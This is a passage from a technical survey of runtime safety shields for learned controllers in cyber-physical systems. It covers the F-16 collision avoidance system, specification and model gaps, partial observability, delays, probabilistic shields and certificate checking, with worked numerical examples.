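All these results come from simulations and games. The longest record of real use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16, where the black-box controller is a human pilot. The system continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and climbed hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The pilot's commands pass unchanged until the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground. The system then flies the maneuver itself.

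The US Air Force introduced the system in 2014 and by 2019 credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. One of the pilots was the student who lost consciousness in the turn described earlier. Other pilots fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. The system does not have to tell these causes apart, because the same maneuver corrects for all of them. Training, the equivalent of debugging for a pilot, reduces such errors but cannot eliminate them.

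The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. This ranking is a practical form of minimum interference. Pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The number of aircraft saved does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out collisions the system missed and recoveries it started unnecessarily. The F-16 system is also closer to a Simplex design than to a computed shield, since engineers chose the recovery maneuver by hand. The pilot can override the maneuver, which a neural network behind a shield should not be able to do. Still, the record shows that a component can prevent real accidents without any information about the inside of the controller.

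### The fault behind the shield

The eight-car platoon shows what can happen when the fault stays in the controller. After a correction, the network often issued another unsafe command at the next step, and the shield sometimes had to make several corrections in a row before the cars reached a state that the network could handle. The traffic light that stuck on red was a milder case, because its network recovered between corrections.

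Shielding also doesn't reveal why the controller fails. An engineer who sees 1,080 interventions knows that something is wrong with the network, but not whether the cause is its training data, reward or size. The same cause may produce other faults that the specification does not cover, and the shield will not correct them.

Performance can also fall. Shi and colleagues measured how many steps a system takes to settle into a steady state. The networks took 13.3 steps on average without a shield and 23.6 with AEGIS, while the shields' own formulas took 25.1, so the shield removed most of the networks' advantage in speed. This effect is surprisingly large for a shield that intervened only about once in three runs, and Shi and colleagues do not explain it in detail. Part of the reason may be that a correction puts the system on a new path, which they observe can bring new dangers that require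 further corrections.

A controller trained behind a shield may never have learned to be safe without one, so the shield has to stay on after training. This is true under both of the scoring rules that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, though for different reasons.

One training rule penalizes the learner when the shield rejects its command. If the learner chooses "accelerate" near the cliff and the shield sends "brake" instead, the learner becomes less likely to choose "accelerate" there again. But the penalties cover only situations that came up in training. A neural network also has to estimate the value of commands in states it has never seen, and those estimates can be wrong, so the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid every unsafe command.

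Under the other rule, the rejected command receives the reward that the replacement earned. If braking earns 10 points, "accelerate" also earns 10 points, because choosing it results in braking, so training favors neither command. An optimal policy for the shielded system may therefore issue unsafe commands all the time and rely on the shield to replace them. This causes no harm while the shield is active, but without it the policy could cause a crash immediately.

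A preemptive shield creates the same dependence, because the learner never tries the unsafe commands and so never learns how bad they are. An operator who wants to remove the shield later, for example to save computing time, would have to treat the network as an untested controller.

### Repairing the controller with data from the shield

An engineer can use a shield and still repair the network. Each intervention provides a state, the network's wrong command in that state and a safe alternative, which is much of what the engineer needs to train the network further.

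*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a neural network with a safety controller that predicts unsafe states and takes over when necessary. Frequent switching between the two worsens performance, so the method uses data from the takeovers to adjust the network, aiming to make takeovers rare or unnecessary. It searches for new weights that satisfy the safety constraints while changing the network's policy as little as possible. In experiments, this worked even when the safety controller had only an approximate model of the plant.

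Another source of data is fuzz testing, which runs a system on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) use it to search for situations in which a trained controller behaves unsafely, as described in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*. They then fuzz again to find sequences of commands that get through those situations safely, and train the controller on these examples. This needs no human expert and no model of the plant's inner workings. It can also find failures before the controller is deployed, while a shield collects data only when the deployed controller makes a mistake.

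Repair of this kind addresses the complaint that shielding only hides faults. But a shield's replacement actions are safe without necessarily being good, so a network that copies too many of them may become as slow as the backup. Neither method normally proves that the repaired network is safe in every state, so the shield should remain, though it will intervene less often.

### When verifying the network is worth it

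If a tool can verify the network, the system needs no shield at run time, so no correction can disturb the controller. A failed verification may also produce a counterexample, which shows the engineer a specific problem before the system goes into use. In the 2026 competition, three tools each found a fault in a simulated airplane's controller in less than seven seconds.

Verification can also help where a shield cannot, as with a network that recognizes traffic signs. The network outputs a label rather than a command to a plant, and a shield that receives only the label "no sign" cannot detect that the picture contained a stop sign. A verification tool can at least prove that small changes to a given picture will not change the label. For a small controller with a good model of its plant, verification is worth trying first, since the attempt often takes only seconds or minutes.

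The methods also depend on each other. Zhu and colleagues had to verify their simple program before using it as a shield. Several benchmarks in the 2026 network competition concern neural networks that mark a control system's safe region, the part of a shield that needs a proof. Better verification tools will therefore make it possible to shield more complicated plants.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines verification with shielding. Before the controller goes into use, verification tools divide its possible inputs into regions where the network is safe and regions where it may be unsafe. A second program merges the potentially unsafe regions into a compact description. At run time, the shield is active only in those regions, and elsewhere the network's commands go straight to the plant. This saves the most time when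 checking a command takes a lot of computation, such as when the shield must solve an optimization problem at every step. The researchers tested the method on two robot navigation tasks and report much lower run-time overhead with the safety guarantee intact.

However, the system is no longer independent of the controller. The map of safe regions describes only one network, and making it requires access to that network's weights. If an engineer retrains the network, there may be new faults in regions where the shield is switched off. The engineer must then repeat the verification or turn the shield back on everywhere.

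## When the specification, the model or the sensors are wrong

A correctly synthesized shield can still leave the plant unprotected. The synthesis program uses a specification and a model that people wrote, and the shield uses sensor readings. If any of these is wrong, the shield's safety proof is still valid, but it doesn't describe the real plant.

### Gaps and conflicts in the specification

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built a shield for a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Under their specification, a state is unsafe if the car is moving faster than 2 meters per second, is less than 5 meters from a pedestrian, and is farther from the crosswalk than the pedestrian. A shield that enforced this specification perfectly would still allow the car to hit someone at exactly 2 meters per second, a fast walking pace.

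Deleting the speed condition would not help, because a pedestrian could then break the rule by walking up to a stopped car. Pedestrians in the model can walk 1 meter in any direction every half second, and the car cannot reverse, so stopping would no longer be a safe response. A better rule might require the car to stand still whenever a pedestrian is within 1 meter, which it could achieve by braking earlier. But somebody has to notice the gap first, and synthesis does not warn about it, because the program treats whatever the specification leaves out as permitted.

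Conflicting requirements are easier to notice, because the winning region is empty. Suppose the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues holds 6 liters instead of 100, so the level must stay between 1 and 5. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, which can add 6 liters. No shield can meet both requirements, although one could meet either alone. The same happens in the 100-liter tank with a 50-second waiting period. Without the three-second rule, a shield for the small tank could open the valve at 3 liters or below and close it at 4 or above. With the rule, a shield can exist only if the tank holds at least 8 liters.

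The designer cannot tell from an empty winning region which rule to relax, and resolving the conflict can create a gap in the specification. If the designer drops the three-second rule, for example, the shield will no longer protect the valve from wear.

### Outside the model, every state counts as a win

The safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues contains a clause that limits what the shield promises. With q for the state of the specification automaton and m for that of the abstraction, the system player wins if every state of the run is in the set

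{(q, m) : q is not the error state, or m is the error state}.

The abstraction moves to its error state when the plant does something that the model rules out. The shield thus enforces the requirement that if the plant behaves as modeled, it satisfies the specification. When the plant departs from the model, this requirement is met whatever the shield does.

The game needs this clause because without it the opponent could make the tank jump from 50 liters to 100 in one second, and no shield could win. But the error state of such an automaton normally has no way out, so after one event that the model rules out, the system player has won whatever happens next. Every command then keeps the game in the winning region, so a shield that follows the construction literally allows them all and stops correcting the controller as soon as the model fails.

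In the water tank example, the model limits the inflow to 2 liters per second, so the shield allows the controller to open the valve when the tank holds 93 liters. If the real inflow reaches 3 liters per second and no water leaves, the tank could soon overflow.

| Seconds after opening | Highest level in the model | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 1 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 99 | 102 |

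The plant leaves the model after one second, and the tank overflows during the third. The shield has followed its rules throughout.

The obvious remedy is a wider model, which covers more of what the real plant might do. But widening the model also rules out more commands, and eventually all of them. If the inflow can reach *r* liters per second, opening the valve is safe up to 99 − 3*r* liters. Raising *r* from 2 to 3 lowers the limit from 93 to 90, which restricts the controller only slightly. But if an engineer who knew almost nothing about the water supply set *r* to 33, the limit would be 0, so opening the valve would never be safe and no shield would exist.

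Cano Córdoba and colleagues made their car model deliberately cautious by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. Because the model rounds positions and speeds, the crosswalk simulation still occasionally reached states for which the game had no safe command. The car never violated the specification in these runs, but the proof did not cover those states.

### Incomplete observations

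Most of the shields described so far read the state of the plant directly, but real sensor readings are often consistent with several states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a partially observable MDP, in which different states can produce the same observation. For example, a robot with a short range of vision may observe the same empty floor for many different positions of a second robot outside that range.

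The shield tracks the set of all states that fit the commands and observations so far. After each command, it replaces every state in the set with its possible successors, then deletes those that do not match the new observation. It allows a command only if every set that could result is in the winning region. This calculation requires the possible transitions but not their probabilities.

The winning region has to consist of sets of states because a set may have no safe command even if each state in it has one. Suppose a drone is in one of two corridors and its sensors cannot distinguish them. In one corridor only "east" avoids a wall, and in the other only "west" does. Neither command is safe in both corridors, so the shield must keep the drone out of this situation. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, but the shields for the six small tasks in the study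 each took at most a few minutes to compute.

In one of these tasks, a robot must reach a door without meeting a faster robot, and the first robot can use a step to scan the whole grid. At one point in a run, the shield ruled out moving south or east, and the robot chose to scan. A scan shrinks the set of possible states, which can make more commands safe.

Carr and colleagues trained controllers for 5,000 episodes per task, counting at most one violation per episode. The table gives averages over the six tasks:

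| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield let the controllers make a few mistakes and learn from the penalties, so they depended on the shield much less, but they still violated the specification occasionally. Giving controllers the set of possible states without a shield did not make them safe.

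The shield's guarantee still depends on the model. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the model must include every transition the real plant can make, but it may also include extra ones. If the specification also requires the system to reach a goal, the model must match the plant's transitions exactly, because an extra one could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

The observations must also be correct. A false reading can remove the true state from the set of possible states that the shield tracks, and the shield's protection then no longer covers the state the plant is in. Later work, such as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), builds shields for partial observability from smaller ones, but this does not correct false readings.

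### Late observations

Sensor data take time to arrive. If the delay is at most δ steps, the shield has a state from δ steps ago and a list of the commands issued since. The shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow a command only if it is safe in every state the plant may have reached in the meantime.

If the plant responds to commands in a fully predictable way, a delayed reading does no harm, because the shield can calculate the present state from the old one. The delay matters when something else also affects the plant. With the valve open, the water tank may have gained up to 2 liters since a reading taken one second ago. A shield with current readings can leave the valve open for another second at levels up to 97 liters, while a shield with a one-second delay can do so only at readings up to 95. In the crosswalk model, every half second of delay adds 1 meter of uncertainty about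 the pedestrian's position.

The synthesis program first solves the game with no delay and discards the states from which the system cannot win. It then solves the game for a delay of one step, discards more states, and repeats this for longer delays up to δ steps. This is sound because a longer delay never makes a losing state winnable. The worst-case time still grows as |S|^δ, where |S| is the number of states.

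The researchers tested this method in a driving simulator on two cars approaching the same intersection. The model has about 1.15 million combinations of positions and speeds. Synthesis took 13 seconds for a delay of half a second and 167 seconds for a delay of 1.5 seconds. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and switched on and off more often, because the other car usually did not do the worst that the model allowed. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested.

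A second experiment measured the cost to performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it at random. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps:

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

A robot whose shield replaces unsafe commands collected 37% fewer treasures when the delay was three steps. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the method to preemptive shields. Both versions assume a maximum delay, so the guarantee no longer holds if a message takes longer.

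### Shields for a set of models

A shield can deal with an uncertain model by protecting against many models at once. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try each command in each state many times, count the outcomes, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each transition. If an outcome never occurs in 10 tries, a 95% interval for its probability runs from 0 to 31%. After 20,000 tries without it, the upper end is about 0.02%.

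The result is a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probabilities for each command instead of a single estimate. In the corresponding game, an adversary picks the worst probabilities in the set. The shield is designed to keep the total probability of a violation below a limit, and it divides that limit among the possible next states.

Suppose the remaining risk budget is 5%. A command has a probability between 10% and 30% of leading to a state where the risk of a violation is 20%, and otherwise leads to a state with no risk. The worst-case risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so the robust shield does not let the controller choose this command every time. A shield that uses a best estimate of 20% for the probability of reaching the risky state would calculate a risk of 4% and allow the command. If the true probability is 30%, that shield exceeds the limit without any sign of a problem.

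Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their shield allows only policies that are safe for every model in the set, and that its restrictions lose essentially no reward compared with the best such policy. They tested it on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples per command and state. With small and moderate samples, shields based on best estimates frequently missed the required level of safety, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields earned less reward when samples were few, but came close to a shield with the exact model as the samples grew. With too few samples, the intervals for some tasks were so wide that no shield existed. They checked safety on only 15 episodes at a time, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than these tests are.

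No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, because it may just be very rare. The method therefore assumes either that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. The samples in the experiments came from a simulator, and if a simulator differs from the real plant, more samples only make the intervals narrower around the wrong values.

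### Models learned from data

Sampling every state of a continuous plant is impossible. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) instead trains a model to predict the next state and bounds the model's error. The method divides the state space into cells and computes the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to every other, allowing for the prediction error, the size of the cells and random disturbances. A program then removes commands until the worst-case probability of a violation is below 5% wherever this is achievable.

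Reed and Lahijanian's largest example is an Earth-observing satellite that switches between 35 modes, such as pointing at the sun, sending data and photographing targets. It must not run low on power or let its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, spin too fast. They collected 125,000 simulated samples for each mode and used a model with six variables and 51,450 states. Building the model took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes.

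The shield guarantees safety only for the next two steps, or two minutes. It could give this guarantee in 59.6% of the model's states, while in another 20.4% no command was safe enough. The researchers then simulated 1,000 missions with random commands. Without the shield, every satellite failed well before completing ten orbits, but all of them lasted the full ten orbits with it. Ten orbits take roughly 15 hours in a low orbit, much longer than the two minutes the proof covers.

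When Reed and Lahijanian required the satellite to stay safe for all time, the program found no safe command in any state. They suggest that their choice of variables caused this. The model records how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction, so it had to allow for both directions, and with no time limit this left no command for the shield to permit.

The error bound also assumes that the satellite's motion is smooth in a precise mathematical sense and that the random disturbances have a known maximum. The engineer must supply a limit on how irregular the motion can be. Data alone cannot establish this limit, because the motion could be more irregular between the sampled points.

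Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume a different structure. In a linear MDP, the probability that command u takes the plant from state x into a region A is

P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u)ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u)ν_d(A).

The engineer supplies the functions φ, called features, and the program estimates the effect of the unknown ν from data. To be conservative, it subtracts a margin from each estimated probability of remaining safe. It then removes states that fall below the required probability, and repeats this until no more states are removed.

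A region found in this way may look safe only by luck, because the program searched the data for one that fits. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore try to certify each new region with separate data, and the shield uses only the regions that pass.

The method was tested on a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Two learning algorithms, a deep Q-network and SARSA, each had 30 training runs. For both, the shield raised the number of runs without a violation from 9 to 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for the deep Q-network but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA, probably because the shield limited the fast movements that the climb requires.

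The method also needs a starting region that the engineer already knows to be safe. The simulated car does not satisfy the theory's assumptions. Its motion is deterministic, so the probability of landing in a given region jumps from 0 to 1 as the starting point crosses a boundary. The theory models this probability as a weighted sum of smooth features, which cannot jump. Hashimoto and colleagues call the linear structure a compromise, not a literal description of the plant. The 30 safe runs are therefore encouraging test results, but the proof does not cover them.

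### Proofs with parameters measured at run time

An engineer often knows the equation that governs a plant but not the numbers in it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves once that the shield is correct for all values of the unknown numbers. The system then measures those numbers as it runs.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The controller commands an acceleration u, and the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield stores a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can brake at a rate of at least

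b = θ_low·B − φ_high,

and from speed v it needs at most v²/(2b) to stop.

Suppose B = 1 and the speed is 4. If the engineer knows only that θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, then b = 0.4 and the shield must reserve 20 units of track. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, then b = 0.85 and the shield needs to reserve only about 9.4 units. The system learns θ by comparing the accelerations it measures under different commands, and it combines many comparisons to reduce the effect of noise.

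Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds only make the shield more permissive. New information therefore cannot turn a state the shield has already accepted into a dangerous one. The proof takes place before the train runs, so the shield only has to update a few numbers and evaluate a formula.

The method can also handle an unknown function, such as a slope that varies along the track. The engineer supplies a limit k on how much the slope's effect can change per meter. A measurement at one point then also bounds the effect on nearby track, and this bound loosens by k for every meter the train travels. This avoids planning for the steepest possible slope everywhere.

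The form of the equation and the assumed size of the measurement noise still have to be right. The train example also treats θ and φ as constants. If rain makes the rails slippery after the system has measured θ on dry track, the true value may fall below the stored bound. The bounds in this design only tighten, so the shield would keep allowing speeds from which the train could no longer stop in time.

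### Detecting that the model no longer fits

A system can also check its model while it runs. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, note that a verified system is safe "only if reality matches the verified model". Their learning system uses only verified commands as long as its observations fit the model. When they do not, it stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model covers. Fulton and Platzer explored this approach in a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

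Under the clause in the safety game, a mismatch with the model lets every command through, whereas here it triggers a cautious response. In the water tank, the mismatch appears after one second, when the level is 96 liters instead of at most 95. Closing the valve immediately would prevent the overflow but break the three-second rule, so the designer has to decide in advance that protecting the valve matters less than preventing an overflow.

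Some mismatches are detected too late to prevent an accident. At speed 4 and 8 units from the edge, the car near the cliff has just enough room to stop. If ice has halved its braking rate, it needs 16 units, but the mismatch can't be detected until the car brakes, when it no longer has room to stop. Detection helps only if it happens while there is still room to respond, for example because the car tested its brakes earlier. The verified model also doesn't describe the system's state after a mismatch, so there is no proof that the system can return to states the model covers.

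The system can also correct the model and compute a new shield. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, 2022) describes earlier work that updates the model's probabilities from observed behavior and recomputes the shield at regular intervals. Until the next update, the shield still uses outdated probabilities.

### A black box inside the shield

The satellite's shield depends on a model that contains a neural network, whose weights are as hard to interpret as those of the learned controller the shield is meant to make safe.

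The network in the shield has an easier task, though. It predicts what will happen over the next minute, and a minute later the system can compare the prediction with the result, whereas a controller's command has no correct answer to compare it with. The calculated error bound also widens where data are scarce, so the shield becomes stricter in unfamiliar states, while an ordinary controller network issues commands there as it does anywhere else. The wider bound matters because Reed and Lahijanian propose to build the model from the same data that trained the controller, so both will have little data on the same situations.

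But the error bound depends on the network, which the method uses to convert each state into a list of features. The method assumes that the satellite behaves the same way in all states with the same features. If the trained network gives the same features to two states in which the satellite behaves differently, the bound can be too small. Ruling this out would require verifying a property of the network's weights.

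The shield still works with any controller, but the engineer has to trust the error bound. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem where a suitable equation exists, because an engineer can read the equation, check the proof and look up the current value of every bound. But an expert has to write a new model and prove it safe for each kind of plant, which may be impractical for a satellite with many interacting subsystems.

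## Whether the computed shield delivers its guarantee

A shielded system may be less safe than its operator expects even if the specification is complete, the model fits the plant and the sensors are accurate. The rule the shield enforces may be weaker than it sounds, the program that computed the shield may have produced an incorrect result, or the shield may respond too late or use rounded numbers.

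### Shields that limit a probability

A shield computed from a safety game prevents every violation, but it exists only if the system can avoid violations with certainty. If a strong gust can blow a drone into a building from anywhere along its route, the environment player can always choose that gust, so the winning region is empty. A shield can then, at most, keep the probability of a crash low.

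Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, computed such shields from an MDP. For every command in every state, a program calculates the lowest probability of a violation that is still achievable after that command, assuming that the safest possible commands follow. This number is the command's risk. The simplest shield has an absolute threshold and blocks every command with a risk above, say, 5%. In some states, however, every command is dangerous, and an absolute threshold would leave none. Jansen and colleagues therefore use a relative threshold. If r_min is the lowest risk of any command in the state, the shield allows a command with risk r when

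δ·r ≤ r_min.

With δ = 0.5, the controller may choose commands up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest commands remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. A relative threshold always leaves at least one command, but if a risk-free command exists, the lowest risk, r_min, is 0, so for any positive δ the shield blocks every command that carries any risk.

The researchers tested this on the game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They calculated each risk over the next ten steps only, because over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1, and because errors in a learned model accumulate. The table shows the share of games won during 300 training games:

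| Maze | Ghosts | Won without the shield | Won with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core. It raised the average score, but its ten-step lookahead is too short to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player.

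### How small risks add up

Thresholds have a deeper problem that a longer horizon would not fix. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) illustrates it with a small model that can be read as a three-leg flight. On each of the first two legs, the controller can choose either a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The third leg has no detour and carries the same 10% risk. The operator wants the total risk of a crash to stay below 20%.

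The shortcut on the first leg passes the test with a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, since the safest continuation is the detour followed by the third leg. The shortcut on the second leg passes by the same calculation. But a controller that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With ten optional shortcuts instead of two, each would still pass at 19%, but taking all ten would bring the total risk to about 69%.

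Each test ignores the risk the controller has already taken and assumes the controller will be as careful as possible from the next step on. A relative threshold of δ = 0.5 also lets both shortcuts through. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely, and later shields share this weakness. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its shield as allowing commands that can meet the threshold "when ignoring past risk". *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a shield without memory may let the system reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. Its shield then allows the safest command and any others that are nearly as safe.

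Jansen and colleagues also consider judging each command by the worst that could follow it. By this measure, taking the shortcut on the first leg has a risk of 27.1% and taking the detour has a risk of 19%, so the shield blocks the shortcut. After the detour, the controller can choose any command without the total risk exceeding 19%. With a limit of 15%, however, the detour is also too risky on the first leg. The shield would then block every command, although a controller that always took the detour would crash only 10% of the time.

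A more flexible solution is to keep a running budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds the remaining risk budget to the state, as the robust shields described earlier do. If the drone starts with a budget of 20% and takes the first shortcut, its budget q for the rest of the flight must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q ≤ 0.2, so q is at most 11.1%. The second shortcut needs a budget of 19%, so the shield blocks it. The researchers prove that the total risk stays within the limit. But the controller has to choose budgets for the possible next states along with each command. A finished controller that outputs only commands doesn't do this, so the controller must be trained for this shield.

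In *Towards Safe AI* (2023), Zhong, Cao and colleagues designed a supervisor for that case. Before accepting a command from an unverified neural network, it estimates the probability that the whole run, including the steps already taken, will be safe. If the estimate falls below the required minimum, a backup controller chooses the command instead. In the drone example, the estimate would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% for the first shortcut, which is acceptable, and 0.9³ = 73% for the second, which is not. The guarantee covers a run of fixed length and holds against the worst disturbances in the model. Zhong and colleagues tested the supervisor in simulation and on a real quadrotor that followed a ground vehicle.

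### Safety and permissiveness cannot both be complete

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enforces the specification for every controller and never interferes with a controller that already satisfies it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield can do both.

The proof uses a five-state model. Suppose the wind carries a drone to a left or a right landing pad with equal probability. At either pad, the controller can land the drone safely or crash it for certain, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A controller that crashes the drone at only one pad, either the left or the right, is within the limit, but one that crashes it at both pads exceeds the limit.

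When the drone arrives at the left pad and the controller issues the fatal command, the shield has no way to determine what the controller would have done at the right pad. If it blocks the command, it may be interfering with a controller that is within the limit. If it allows the command, it must block the fatal command at the right pad, and so interfere with a controller that crashes only there. This problem comes from treating the controller as a black box. An engineer who could read the whole policy could calculate its total risk in advance, but a shield observes only the path the system takes.

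Heck and colleagues therefore look for the best available compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have chosen the safest commands on every path it did not take. It adds up the risk on the actual path and allows only the safest commands once the budget is used up. It never interferes with a controller that is within the limit, but at the landing pads it would let the drone crash at both.
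- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It guarantees the limit, but it blocks the fatal command at both pads and in the experiments was overly strict.
- A saturated shield guarantees the limit and cannot allow any further controller without breaking it. One such shield allows the fatal command at the left pad only.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields each provide one of the two classical guarantees in full and the other in a weakened form. A threshold shield can fail to provide either guarantee, even in weakened form.

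A saturated shield always exists, but nobody has an algorithm that computes one in general. Heck and colleagues approach one step by step with a program that starts from a shield allowing only the safest commands and goes through a log of situations and choices. It adds permission for one choice at a time, recalculates the worst total risk that any controller could cause, and withdraws the permission if that risk exceeds the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because a useless permission granted early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a useful one.

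The same method works without a log. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time it occurs and may allow it from the next run on. It must not change its rules during a run. If it did, it could wait until the drone reached the left or right pad and then allow the fatal command only at that pad. Each decision would be safe on its own, but the drone would crash every time.

The experiments compared these shields on four simulated tasks. The table gives the results for a controller that ignores safety in two drone deliveries, with a limit of 20% on the probability of a crash:

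| Shield | Crashes, 1,859 states | Choices allowed | Crashes, 87,000 states | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all | 91.2% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Threshold | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0% | 16.0% |

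In the larger task, the threshold shield stayed within the limit and allowed the most choices, but nothing guaranteed that result. In the smaller task, it changed nothing. The two new shields with memory allowed far more choices than the classical shield, and all three new shields stayed within the limit. They usually needed about 40,000 recorded steps to come close to their best results. They used up to 432 megabytes of memory, compared with at most about 14 for the classical and threshold shields, and the slowest handled about 700 choices per second. They also require exact knowledge of the MDP.

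### Calculations that stop too early

All these shields depend on probabilities, usually computed by value iteration. The program first assigns a risk of 1 to the unsafe states and 0 to all others. It then recalculates each state's risk from the risks of its possible successors, and repeats until the numbers hardly change.

Small changes do not show that the numbers are close to the truth. Suppose a drone hovers in fog. At each step it crashes with probability 0.1%, lands safely with probability 0.1%, and otherwise keeps hovering. A crash and a landing are equally likely, so the true risk is 50%. Value iteration computes

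vₙ₊₁ = 0.001 + 0.998·vₙ, starting from v₀ = 0.

The first two results are 0.001 and 0.001998. If the program stops when a round changes the result by less than 0.001, it stops there and reports a risk of 0.2%. A shield with a 5% threshold would then let the controller fly into the fog.

A stricter stopping rule helps in this example, but a model with smaller probabilities may need an even stricter one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that value iteration gives only a lower bound on the risk, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

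Interval iteration runs a second calculation that starts from 1 instead of 0, so the true risk always lies between the two results. In the fog example, the interval after two rounds is still 0.2–99.8%, which is too wide to use. It narrows to 43–57% after 1,000 rounds and 49.9–50.1% after 3,000. The program stops when the interval is narrow enough and uses the upper end. It must first handle loops in which the system can stay forever, because the upper result may otherwise remain too high there. Two newer methods, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration, also give reliable bounds, and none of the three is clearly the fastest overall.

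### Transitions that sampling misses

For continuous plants, an error can enter before the game is solved. The grid method requires computing which cells the plant can reach from each cell, and for many systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, no algorithm can determine this exactly. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues use simulation instead. They simulate every command from a regular pattern of points in each cell and record where the plant ends up.

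The game includes a transition only if one of these simulations produces it. In the bouncing-ball task, a narrow band of heights and speeds between the sample points might lead to a dead ball. The game would then omit that transition, and the shield might allow a fatal command. The researchers state that this method cannot give hard guarantees, and they offer statistical evidence instead. One example is the later test, which had no failures in 10,000 runs. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

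A sound method has to overestimate the reachable cells, for example by bounding the plant's motion from every point of the cell at once. The overestimate may include cells the plant cannot reach, which makes the shield stricter. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) found that memory limits how fine the grid can be, so this approach works best for plants with few variables.

### Checking the shield instead of the program that computed it

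A synthesis program is large and may contain errors. An engineer does not have to trust it if its result comes with a certificate, which is extra information that a much simpler program can use to check the result.

For probabilities, the certificate can be a table that assigns a number b(s) to every state s. Every unsafe state must have the value 1. For every other state, some command must satisfy

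b(s) ≥ the average of b over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

If the table passes this test, the risk from state s is at most b(s), as long as the system uses only commands that satisfy the inequality. The average value of b then never rises between steps. It starts at b(s), and each crashed run counts as 1 in the average, so the share of runs that crash cannot exceed b(s). Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shields from such tables.

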